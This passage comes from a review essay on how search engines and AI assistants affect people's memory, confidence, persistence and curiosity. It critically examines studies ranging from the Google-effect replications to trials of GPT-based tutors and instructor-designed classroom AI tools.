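In the third experiment, students saw a message after each statement that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder or erased it. They later recognised 93% of the statements they thought had been erased, compared with 88% of those saved and 85% of those saved in a named folder. But they were better at remembering which statements the computer had saved than which it had erased.

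In the fourth experiment, the computer put each statement in a folder with a generic name such as "Facts" or "Data". Students recalled 23% of the statements but could name the right folder for 49%. This comparison makes their memory for folders look better than it was, because they had to recall the statements without help, whereas the question about folders reminded them of the statement (which folder held the one about the ostrich?) and they had only a few folders to choose from.

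The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that none of the four experiments involved the internet. Students might have done the same with a notebook or a friend. People may put less work into learning what they can look up. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (Donet, Marshall and Serra, 2025) supports this explanation with an experiment by Kelly and Risko, in which participants spent much less time studying word lists they expected to have in front of them later. If that is all that happens, people's memory is unharmed, and they could learn the same facts if they expected to have to remember them.

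Remembering less could still matter for curiosity if, as Metcalfe's theory implies, a remembered answer makes related questions feel within reach.

### The failed replications

Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce the first experiment. Camerer and others repeated it with 234 people as part of the Social Sciences Replication Project (2018), which covered 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They found no significant evidence that hard questions slowed responses to computer words.

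Sparrow objected that Camerer's team had changed the procedure. In her experiment, students had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for every word, while Camerer's participants memorised one number for a whole block of words. His participants also saw the words repeatedly, and some of the words had become dated since she collected her data in 2006. Camerer's team had to guess at some of these details because the original researchers hadn't supplied their materials when asked.

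Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, took account of these objections. He gave participants a new number before each word, showed every word only once and used current terms such as "WhatsApp", after checking that people associated them with the internet. He tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the 89 who were 44 or younger, so that the sample was closer in age to Sparrow's students. They responded to computer words 4 milliseconds faster than to other words after hard questions and 71 milliseconds slower after easy ones, which is, if anything, the reverse of the original pattern.

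The Bayes factor was 5 in favour of no effect, which is moderate evidence. It has the same weakness as Liquin's analysis, which used similar default settings. Hesselmann says his study doesn't settle the matter.

He also found problems in the original paper. It is unclear whether Sparrow tested 46 students or 69, and her statistics don't quite fit either number. The main result came from only four words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), and the paper doesn't explain why she chose them. If each student saw each word once, as Sparrow has said, the result depends on only a few key presses per person.

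There is now little reason to believe that hard questions automatically make people think of computers. But these replications didn't repeat the other three experiments, so they aren't evidence against the finding that people remember less of what they expect a computer to save.

### What the meta-analysis adds

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants. They describe the average effect as moderate and statistically significant. On their scale, a moderate effect is a d of about 0.5. They also give averages for five kinds of outcome.

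| What the studies measured | Average effect (d) | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance under mental load | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own thinking and memory | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Other cognitive measures | 0.56* | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain activity and other physiological measures | 1.01* | −0.12 to 2.13 |

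\* Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The individual results ranged from d = −0.85 to d = 4.38. A d of 4.38 would mean the two groups hardly overlapped, which is so unusual in psychology that it ought to prompt a check of the original data. The studies also differ so much that it is hard to say what their average represents. Gong and Yang's examples include two that are not about looking things up: a comparison of reading on screen and on paper, and a smartphone programme to train older people's memory.

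The meta-analysis left out unpublished studies and checked for publication bias only by judging whether a plot of the results looked roughly symmetrical. Of the explanations it tested for why results varied, only region mattered, accounting for 13% of the variation. It concludes that North Americans are especially susceptible, but its coefficient for North America is negative (−1.04), which on its own scale seems to mean that studies there found smaller effects than studies in Asia. It also says that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but neither factor appears among those it tested. The pooled figure deserves little weight, and the individual experiments are more informative.

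### The habit of looking things up

Using Google once may make people more likely to use it again, even if hard questions don't make them think of it automatically. Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) tested this in three experiments that began with hard trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution. One group had to answer from memory and the other had to use Google. Both groups then got easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could choose whether to search.

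The people who had started with Google used it more for the easy questions and spent less time trying to remember before they turned to it. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*, 30% of them didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) describes a version in which the difference persisted even though people had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch to search.

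Participants also got more answers right when they searched. Someone who looks up what a baby goat is called may want to know just as much as someone who tries to remember. The experiments found a change in how people look for information, but they can't show whether people become more or less inclined to ask their own questions, because the researchers supplied all the questions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*, looked for a change over days instead of minutes. Chinese university students spent more than an hour a day for six days searching for the answers to obscure questions, such as the age of the first animal sent into space. Before and after this training, they lay in a brain scanner and tried to recall answers they had just looked up. The researchers included ten questions that the students had never seen, and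 later asked how strong an impulse they had felt to search for the answers. The average rating rose from 3.66 before the training to 4.48 after it.

Wang and colleagues give the effect size as 1.68, but dividing the rise by the standard deviation of the ratings gives about 0.6. The study had no control group, and only 31 of the 40 students finished it. The students might have reported a stronger impulse the second time because they had done the procedure before, or because a week of searching had made the study's purpose obvious. The scans showed more activity in brain regions involved in self-control, which Wang and colleagues interpret as an effort to resist the urge to search, but those regions are also active in many other kinds of mental work.

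The stronger impulse to look things up, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign of dependence, could also be curiosity. They suggest that curiosity about the new questions may have contributed to it. A week of getting answers might also have made the students want more of them, as Murayama's reward-learning cycle predicts. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to ask the students how much they wanted to know each answer, as well as how much they wanted to search for it.

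Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) studied whether people try less hard to answer questions when they can search the internet. According to Donet and colleagues, people with internet access gave up on recalling answers far more often than people without it, and sometimes sooner. Help was still available during the experiment, as it was in Rett and Walker's experiment with children, so the result doesn't show whether people give up sooner after help is removed.

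Donet and colleagues add that Ferguson's participants may never have known many of the answers, and someone who has never learned a fact has no reason to search their memory for it. They therefore had students in their own experiment learn 20 English words paired with Dutch-like words until they had recalled every pair correctly. Some students repeated the pairs by rote, while others made up associations, such as linking "kip", the Dutch word for chicken, to the cheeping of chicks. In a later test, students who couldn't remember a word could click "Don't know" to see a picture of a Google Translate page with the answer. The students who had made up associations clicked it less often and generally tried for longer first.

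So people don't always take an answer as soon as it's available. How long they try seems to depend partly on whether they have clues to follow, which fits Metcalfe's finding that curious students often preferred a hint. But everyone in Donet's experiment had the option of seeing the answers, so it doesn't show how much longer they would have tried without it.

There is very little evidence on whether years of searching change any of this. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review by Wilmer, Sherman and Chein (2017), found that most research on phones and thinking was correlational and that no long-term study allowed general conclusions. Smartphones had become so common that researchers could hardly assign people at random to live without one. A rare experiment in the review gave smartphones to people who had never had one, and they became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger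 one later. They might also become less willing to wait for answers, but people use smartphones for much more than finding answers, so the change may not have come from searching.

*Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* reports that people who use the internet often tend to have better memory for events. This may just be because people with good memories use the internet more.

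### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People have always relied on what others know. Medical Xpress' *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) gives the example of a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter who build a house together. Each knows whom to ask about the other trades, and the plumber doesn't come away thinking he can wire a house. The system works as long as they keep track of who knows what.

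In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in nine experiments that searching the internet makes people worse at keeping track of what they themselves know. In the basic version, some participants searched for explanations of things like how a zip works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without looking anything up. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about these topics. They also thought their brains would be more active while they answered. The effect appeared even when the search engine returned nothing useful.

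Eliseev and Marsh (2023) reproduced this result in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. In four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain things higher than people who only read the same explanations. Pictures on the web pages didn't account for the difference. In the last experiment, some participants saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations, without searching themselves. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think that glimpsing the text makes it seem familiar when people read it properly, and that they mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

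Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people that used factual questions instead of explanations. Participants answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who had used Google were more confident in their own memory and predicted higher scores on a second test taken without outside help.

Speed seems to be part of the reason searching makes people overconfident. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* describes a further experiment in which some participants used a version of Google that took 25 seconds to show its results. They were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who hadn't searched. Ward's explanation is that a fast answer arrives before people have time to realize they didn't know it. In another version, he had people write down their own answer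 before searching, which also prevented the overconfidence.

Ward also compared Google with Wikipedia. People answered 50 questions using one or the other, then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said where each answer had come from. Google users were more likely to credit themselves with answers they had found online. Ward suggests that Wikipedia's longer articles leave people with more reminders that they looked something up.

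Ward's main result could also mean that his unaided participants lost confidence while the Google users kept theirs. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports that people rate their knowledge, intelligence and memory lower after a hard quiz. That effect can't explain the results of Eliseev and Marsh, whose comparison group read the explanations and took no quiz. On either reading of Ward's result, the people with fast answers were less aware of what they didn't know, so the distinction matters less for curiosity than it might seem.

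Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, tested the features that make a search engine most like an AI assistant, such as the answer boxes shown above the links. They found that getting answers this easily made people more confident in their own knowledge. AI assistants may not have the same effect, because *Mind or Machine?* reports that people who asked a digital agent did not gain confidence in their own minds.

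### From overconfidence to less curiosity

According to the information-gap theory, curiosity starts when people notice that they don't know something. The slowed version of Google in Ward's study gave participants 25 seconds to notice. An instant answer may close the gap before people notice it. If they then think they knew the answer themselves, they will also expect to know more about the next question.

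Under Golman and Loewenstein's formula, someone who is 90% sure of an answer should be about half as curious as someone evenly split between two answers. If searching for other things raised a person's confidence that they knew why cloudy nights are warmer from 50% to 90%, their curiosity about the question would fall by about half, even though they had learned nothing about clouds.

A rise that large is unlikely, and the direction of the effect on curiosity is also uncertain. Curiosity often peaks at middling confidence, so someone who at first feels they know almost nothing could become more curious as their confidence grows. Metcalfe's theory also predicts that people who wrongly feel they almost know an answer will want it more. Overconfidence should therefore harm curiosity most when people already think they understand a subject fairly well.

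A new question can expose the false confidence. Someone who feels well informed about the weather may find, when a child asks why cloudy nights are warmer, that they can't explain it. But if they ask a search engine before trying to explain it themselves, they may never notice the gap in their knowledge. So the order in which people think and search matters more than how often they search.

### Guessing before searching

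Trying to answer a question before seeing the answer takes only a few seconds and seems to help people learn. *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes a 2009 experiment by Kornell and others in which people had to learn 60 pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For half the pairs, they saw both words for 13 seconds. For the rest, they saw only the first word and had eight seconds to guess the second, then saw the correct pair for five. They later remembered more of the pairs they had guessed at, even though most of their guesses were wrong and they had seen the correct pairs for less than half as long.

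Giebl, Mena and colleagues (2021), in *Answer First or Google First?*, tested whether people learn more if they attempt a problem before searching for help. Participants learned some basic programming concepts and then received a problem that required something new. Some had to attempt it before consulting a simulated Google page, while others could consult the page immediately. Those who tried first did better on a later test of applying what they had learned, and they had a better grasp of the material they had studied before the search. The benefit seemed larger for people with more programming experience, perhaps because they had more knowledge to draw on in their attempt.

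Giebl and her co-authors then tested the same idea with simpler questions. According to the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2022), people remembered an answer better if they had thought about what it might be before googling it.

The advantage may not depend on a deliberate pause. In two experiments reported in *Pretesting can be beneficial even when using the internet to answer questions*, Storm, James and Stone (2021) found that people remembered material better if they had faced questions about it before studying, whether they had tried to answer from memory or had used Google. The researchers had expected the Google users to miss out on this benefit. Having a question in mind may account for some of the benefit, or people may guess without being told to while they type. Either way, the result is an argument against treating every quick search as a lost chance to think.

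People don't always learn more by searching than by being told. KQED describes a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, that compared people who searched for information with people who read it on a screen. The readers learned more, even though the searchers had found the same information. The paper's explanation is that people who see how to find something again are less likely to store it in memory. Trying to answer a question helps people learn, but if that explanation is right, the effort of searching isn't valuable in itself, and an assistant that removes it may not take away much.

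People may need some persuading to make that attempt. Giebl asked people about an imaginary Google feature that would prompt them to think before showing any results, and found signs that they would be more willing to use it if it came with hints. The hints didn't reduce the benefit for memory. This is limited evidence that people would accept some delay if they had hints to help them. But people might not use a real feature the way they say they would, especially when they're busy.

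Giebl lists greater curiosity as one possible reason why guessing helps. Guessing might also make people more aware of what they don't know, or call to mind related ideas that help them remember the answer. Her main experiments measured how much people remembered, so they can't show which explanation is right. The research on guessing that did measure curiosity, such as *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, found that people become more curious after trying to predict an answer, but it didn't involve search engines.

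The other search studies don't measure curiosity directly either. Sparrow measured recall, Storm counted searches, and Fisher and Ward asked people how much they thought they knew. Wang's rating of the impulse to search comes closest, but it mixes wanting an answer with wanting to use a search engine. None of these researchers ran the obvious experiment, which would assign people to use fast Google, slow Google or no Google, then ask how curious they are about a set of new questions and see which ones they choose to pursue.

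Hesselmann asked his participants what they normally do when they can't answer a hard general knowledge question. Of the 78 who replied, 57 said they would look it up online, 14 would ask someone who might know and 7 would drop the question. Nobody asked a similar group in 1990, so we can't tell whether search engines made people more inclined to pursue such questions or only changed where they look.

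## Experiments with AI assistants

In many of the search engine studies, participants could still get help while researchers took their measurements. Some experiments with AI assistants remove the assistant and record what people do next. These experiments are short, and few measure anything close to curiosity, but they are the most direct evidence so far on whether instant answers make people give up sooner.

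### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited and paid online. In the first, participants solved fraction problems ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Some had GPT-5 beside each problem, already supplied with the solution, so typing "answer?" for the second example could immediately return 11/20. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem. While they had the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than those working alone. After it was removed, they solved fewer and skipped more.

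The second experiment added a short pretest. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar with three worked examples, which disappeared from the screen when the other group lost its assistant, so both groups lost something. The third used practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would respond to the other text. They had the assistant for five questions and then answered three without it. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

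| Experiment | People analysed, with and without the assistant | Skipped in the final test | d | Solved in the final test | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 and 120 | 20% and 11% | 0.27 | 57% and 74% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 308 and 277 | 10% and 7% | 0.10* | 71% and 77% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading | 85 and 83 | 8% and 1% | 0.42 | 76% and 89% | −0.42 |

\* Too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

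Each test had only three problems. The group that had lost its assistant skipped more problems than the comparison group did, by about one for every four people in the first experiment, one for every eleven in the second, and one for every five in the third. In the reading experiment, the comparison group skipped only two or three problems in total, so the d of 0.42 is based on roughly 20 skips by the other group. Some of those may have been careless clicks, because Liu and colleagues also counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip.

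Most people skipped no problems. In the first experiment, the average skip rate was 20% with a standard deviation of 36 points, which is only possible if a minority skipped two or all three problems. The extra skipping therefore probably came more from a few people giving up on the test than from everyone becoming slightly less persistent.

### Who was left in the analysis

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. Someone who hated fractions and skipped every problem would have been excluded if working alone, but with the assistant could have copied three answers and stayed in.

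By a rough calculation, if the excluded participants would have skipped about half of the test problems, including them all would erase the difference between the groups. Half is a plausible guess for people who couldn't or wouldn't solve three of the first twelve problems.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and in the second experiment they screened people with the pretest instead. This removed 41 people from each group, and the difference in skipping shrank from nine percentage points to three. In the reading experiment, they excluded 19 of 104 people with the assistant and 14 of 97 without it. To check whether that mattered, they also removed the two lowest scorers from the assistant group, and the skipping rates were still 6% with the assistant and 1% without it.

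The average effect across the three experiments, weighted by precision, is a d of about 0.20. Without the first experiment, it is about 0.17, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.32. An effect on skipping therefore probably exists, but it looks small and could be close to zero.

### People who asked for answers

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and only they skipped more than the people who had worked alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification skipped slightly less than the people who had worked alone, and the 12% who hadn't used the assistant skipped as often as them.

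This is only a correlation, and the groups may have differed from the start despite their similar pretest results. The non-users solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. They can't have learned anything from an assistant they ignored, so they were probably already better at fractions. If the pretest failed to detect that, it could also have failed to detect a difference in willingness to try.

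Random assignment gets around part of this problem. If the assistant affected only the 61% who asked it for answers, the three-point difference between the full groups implies an average effect of about five points on those people. Answer-seekers exceeded the comparison group by six points, so the kind of person who asks for answers needn't explain much of that gap. But the five-point estimate is as uncertain as the three-point difference it is based on, and the true effect could be zero.

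### What a skipped problem means

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. But people are more likely to skip problems they can't do, so the two are hard to separate. The comparison group, who worked alone, had practised for the whole session and saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice. The comparison group may have skipped less because this practice had made the test easier for them.

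The reading experiment is less open to this objection, since five practice questions can't do much to improve an adult's reading. But the test questions followed the same pattern as the practice questions. A better test would switch people to a task the practice couldn't help with, as Eisenberger and Masterson did with anagrams.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. One is that people who have watched an assistant finish a problem in seconds start to expect that speed, so working alone feels like more effort than it used to. They add that the effect could reinforce itself, because the harder unaided work seems, the more tempting it is to delegate the next task.

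Their other explanation is that people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they can do. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) summarises two related studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which people with AI help reasoned more accurately but substantially overestimated how well they had done. It isn't clear how this would affect persistence. Someone with an inflated view of their ability might quit in surprise at the first hard problem, or keep going because they expect to solve it.

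Neither explanation has much to do with curiosity, since few people are likely to have been curious about the value of (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The experiments also tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### Boredom after the assistant has gone

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people how they felt about working alone after working with an AI assistant. In four experiments with 3,562 participants, some people did one task with ChatGPT and then a different one without it, while others did both alone. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). With ChatGPT, people wrote longer and more analytical performance reviews and warmer emails. Dataconomy reports that the benefit disappeared on the second task, and that people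 who had used ChatGPT on the first sometimes did slightly worse than those who had worked alone on both.

In their summary for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*, Wu and her colleagues say that when people moved from using ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. Both measures stayed roughly the same for people who worked alone on both tasks.

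Percentage changes in ratings are hard to interpret. A rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3 out of 7 is a 20% increase, but people who give a rating of 3 are still not very bored. The percentages also can't be compared with the d values from other experiments, because they don't account for how much people's ratings vary.

A motivation rating can fall from one task to the next in two ways. Suppose everyone starts with a rating of 4.5 for ordinary writing. If ChatGPT makes the first task more fun and raises the rating to 5, going back to 4.5 counts as a 10% drop, although motivation for ordinary writing hasn't changed. A fall from 4.5 to 4 would support the worry about lost motivation, because people would then find ordinary writing less interesting than they would have without ChatGPT.

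Even a rating below that of people who had always worked alone could reflect the contrast with having just used AI. An ordinary bicycle feels heavy for a while after an electric one, but the rider hasn't become weaker. Wu and her colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation. They argue that ChatGPT takes over the most demanding, and therefore most stimulating, parts of the work, and that people notice a sharp contrast when they return to working alone.

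Their results on control support the same conclusion. People felt less in control of the task while using ChatGPT, but regained that feeling once they worked alone. According to self-determination theory, their motivation should then have recovered too, but it fell. Loss of control therefore can't easily explain why they were bored by the second task, though it could explain any drop in enjoyment during the first.

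The last of the four experiments added groups that worked alone before using ChatGPT or used it for both tasks. Dataconomy reports that the order mattered, which makes it unlikely that people were just getting tired of writing. But a lasting loss of motivation and a temporary contrast between the tasks would both depend on the order, so the result fits either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people about their motivation again after an hour or a day, or give them an enjoyable task unlike the first and see how long they kept at it.

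Even if the contrast fades, it could still do harm in ordinary life. Many people move between assisted and unaided work several times a day. If the unaided parts always feel dull by comparison, people may start to avoid them, so the feeling would never wear off. Liu and colleagues describe much the same loop, and neither version has been tested.

Other experiments looked at how people feel while using the assistant, so contrast with an earlier task can't explain the results. Mei, Brewis and colleagues, in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity*, had 225 university students do a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it produced more creative work but found writing it less rewarding. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who were only passively involved in the early, creative stage of a task could be less satisfied and produce worse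 work. Stronger writers may suffer more from being left out of that stage, which fits the older finding that rewards undermine motivation mainly when people were already keen. Lee, Yin and Jia likewise conclude that the psychological effects of AI at work depend on how people use it, and that active collaboration may preserve their sense of agency and competence.

### A summary with the sources attached

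*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) comes closer to studying how people find out about a subject, which the tasks with fractions and performance reviews did not involve. In seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a practical topic from either an assistant's summary or ordinary web links, and then usually wrote advice for a friend.

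In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to research how to plant a vegetable garden. They could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, felt that they had learned less and put less effort into writing their advice, which was shorter and contained fewer facts. Their advice was also less original, in that it was more similar from person to person (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

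To check whether ChatGPT had simply given people less varied material to draw on, Melumad and Yun let 1,979 people type a single query and then showed all of them the same facts, either as linked web pages or as one summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others saw its AI summary. The difference appeared in both experiments. Melumad and Yun then gave advice to 1,501 other people who didn't know its source. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), these people found the advice based on assistants less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

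Melumad and Yun describe this as shallower knowledge, but their evidence is mostly what people wrote and how much they felt they had learned. Someone who knows a lot about tomatoes may still write only two lines of advice to an imaginary friend. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so many had little reason to do more than the minimum. The same pattern appeared in later experiments on topics that mattered more to the participants.

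The result also seems to conflict with the 2021 paper in which people who read information on a screen learned more than people who searched for it. Both findings may hold if being given a text helps people remember its contents, while choosing and combining several sources gives them more to say about the topic.

The experiment most relevant to curiosity gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT that put live web links beside its summary. Only about one in four clicked any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. The ChatGPT users still reported shallower knowledge than people who had used a standard Google search. Melumad concludes that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the original sources.

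This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of Le Cunff's prediction that questions will become endpoints. Most people did stop at the summary, but that is weak evidence that they had become less curious. People using ordinary Google have to open a page to learn anything, so their clicks don't show extra curiosity, and people with a good summary may not need to click. The links also led to the sources of an answer they already had. Someone who read about planting tomatoes and then wondered why they split after rain would be more likely to type another question.

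A fairer comparison would wait until both groups had written their advice, then offer them more material about gardening and record who chose to keep reading. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the work for Science News Explores, thinks the experiments show that assistants reduce people's motivation to do their own thinking. He adds that people could get some of the benefits of searching by following the links or checking the facts, but they tend not to unless prompted.

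### Hints instead of answers

If complete answers cause the harm, an assistant that gives hints should cause less of it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer.

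KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those with textbooks. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm.

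Students who used the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who used a textbook, but they knew no more afterward. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the tutor drew on teachers' knowledge of the material too.

Bastani and colleagues measured students' test performance. Students with GPT Base may have scored lower because they had done less of the mathematics themselves during practice, because they gave up sooner in the test, or both. The 17% difference in scores is therefore strong evidence about learning but only indirect evidence about persistence. Liu's second experiment did measure persistence. People who asked for hints skipped no more problems than those who worked alone, but they had chosen to ask for hints, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

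Withholding answers can also discourage students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with human tutors supervising what it wrote. The students it helped did better on new problems. The tutors approved the vast majority of its suggestions, and one praised it for asking good questions that the tutor hadn't thought of. But another said that students quite often got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question", so the tutor had to override it. This is one tutor's impression from an interview, but it suggests that an assistant that only asks questions could make students less willing to continue than one that simply told them the answer.

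Trifonov and Levit add that replacing an answer with a question doesn't always make the learner do the thinking. If a tutor asks "What happens if you divide both sides by three?", a student who then does the division is carrying out the tutor's solution. They favour having the learner attempt the important step first, then giving as much help as the learner needs to make progress, including a direct explanation when further struggle would be pointless. The experiments on trying before searching led to similar advice. Trifonov and Levit's paper is a position paper, and they present its predictions for others to test.

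Rules against giving answers have also worked outside ordinary lessons. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that mentoring with AI helped socioeconomically disadvantaged students regulate their own learning when the assistant focused on strategy and reflection and wasn't allowed to do the work for them. It concludes that an assistant's educational value may depend less on the model than on the rules and teaching around it.

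### Software that gets children to ask

Hints still help people answer a question that someone else asked, but Rania Abdelghani, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others have built software that encourages children to think of their own questions. Desvaux and colleagues, including Abdelghani and Oudeyer, review this work.

In an experiment by Alaimi and others (2020), primary school children read a short text, such as one about living conditions on Mars. An on-screen character then gave them a cue about something they probably didn't know, such as "using powerful spaceships", and invited them to ask a question about it. Afterwards, the children were better at asking such questions without cues. Abdelghani and others (2022) found the same, and the children in their experiment also learned more when they explored a subject by themselves.

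These cues work somewhat like the bar that Frede and colleagues showed above each chapter, because they make a gap in the child's knowledge visible. Experts had to write thousands of them by hand, but in a later study by Abdelghani and others, cues written by a language model worked just as well. So a language model, which can fill such gaps in seconds, can also be designed to point them out.

Abdelghani (2024) also trained children to recognise what they did and didn't know and to follow up the gaps. The training made them better at starting inquiries and forming questions. They were also better at judging their own knowledge straight after the training, but this improvement had gone by a later test. That is a good reason to be careful with any result measured on the day, including the unfavourable ones from Liu and Wu.

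Being able to ask good questions is different from wanting to ask them. A child who writes a question because an on-screen character invited one has learned a skill, but may not use it at home. The most relevant evidence on wanting to ask comes from an experiment by Gordon and others (2015), which didn't involve a language model. Children did a reading task with a robot, which for some of them behaved as if it were curious, making guesses and suggesting new things to explore. Those children explored more freely than the others.

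Ordinary assistants don't usually behave like this, and children don't necessarily ask them to. Desvaux and colleagues cite preliminary results in which 13- and 14-year-olds with high confidence in language models often accepted the first answer and stopped exploring. They also acknowledge that few attempts to train curiosity in schools have been shown to have lasting effects in everyday settings, and that struggling students tend to benefit more than strong ones.

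### A whole term with an assistant

The largest and longest trial by far had more favourable results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes over three semesters. Instructors designed the AI tools they thought would suit their own students, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later.

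The instructors built very different tools, including practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that replied with questions. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Li and colleagues compared exam results from before and after the instructors introduced the tools, using only exams that students took without AI, mostly with pen and paper in a supervised room. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough for the average student with them to outscore about 63% of students without them. The data are compatible with a wide range of effects, from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

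After months of using an assistant, these students did better on an exam without AI, unlike those who used GPT Base in Turkey. Long use of an assistant therefore doesn't have to leave people worse off when they lose access to it. But the students in the waiting classes could presumably use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial may have compared a teacher's AI assistant with a general one as much as it compared AI with no AI. In that case, it supports well-designed assistants but doesn't show that ordinary ones are harmless.

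Li and colleagues also measured engagement, using whatever each class recorded, such as attendance, completed homework or time spent on the course website. They detected no change in engagement (−0.07 standard deviations) or in students' course ratings (−0.11). The true effect on engagement could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.20, a range that excludes a collapse but includes a drop as large as the effect Liu and colleagues found on skipping. Attendance and homework are also mostly compulsory, so they are poor measures of what students would do by choice.

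Students' voluntary use of the AI varied a lot. One instructor said that some people used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once", and another saw use rise as deadlines approached, which looks more like concern about passing than curiosity. In an end-of-course survey, students who thought the AI had improved their experience outnumbered those who thought it had made it worse by 16 to 1. However, only about four in ten students replied, and those who liked the AI also tended to like the course.

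About half of the students who commented on what they valued mentioned practice and exam preparation, and some liked having "endless problems" to work on. One liked that the tool gave hints instead of immediately giving homework answers. Among those who said what they would change, 23.5% wanted to use AI more regularly during the course, 8.6% wanted less of it, and 4% worried about relying on it too much. An instructor noticed that fewer students came to office hours, which might mean they had fewer unanswered questions or were asking them elsewhere.

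Other research on education is also favourable on average. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025 in which language models had moderate positive effects on students' feelings and motivation. In one of them, the effects on autonomy and agency were smaller and more fragile than those on knowledge and skills. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites further experiments in which AI-assisted teaching motivated students more than conventional teaching did.

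Averages like these don't contradict Wu's results, because being motivated in a course that includes an assistant is different from being motivated after losing one. Li and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research for lasting only hours or weeks, not assigning students at random, or testing them while they still had AI help. The novelty of a technology can also make it exciting for a few weeks. The favourable results are good evidence that assistants can make studying more appealing, but they don't show what happens to students' interest in a subject without the assistant.

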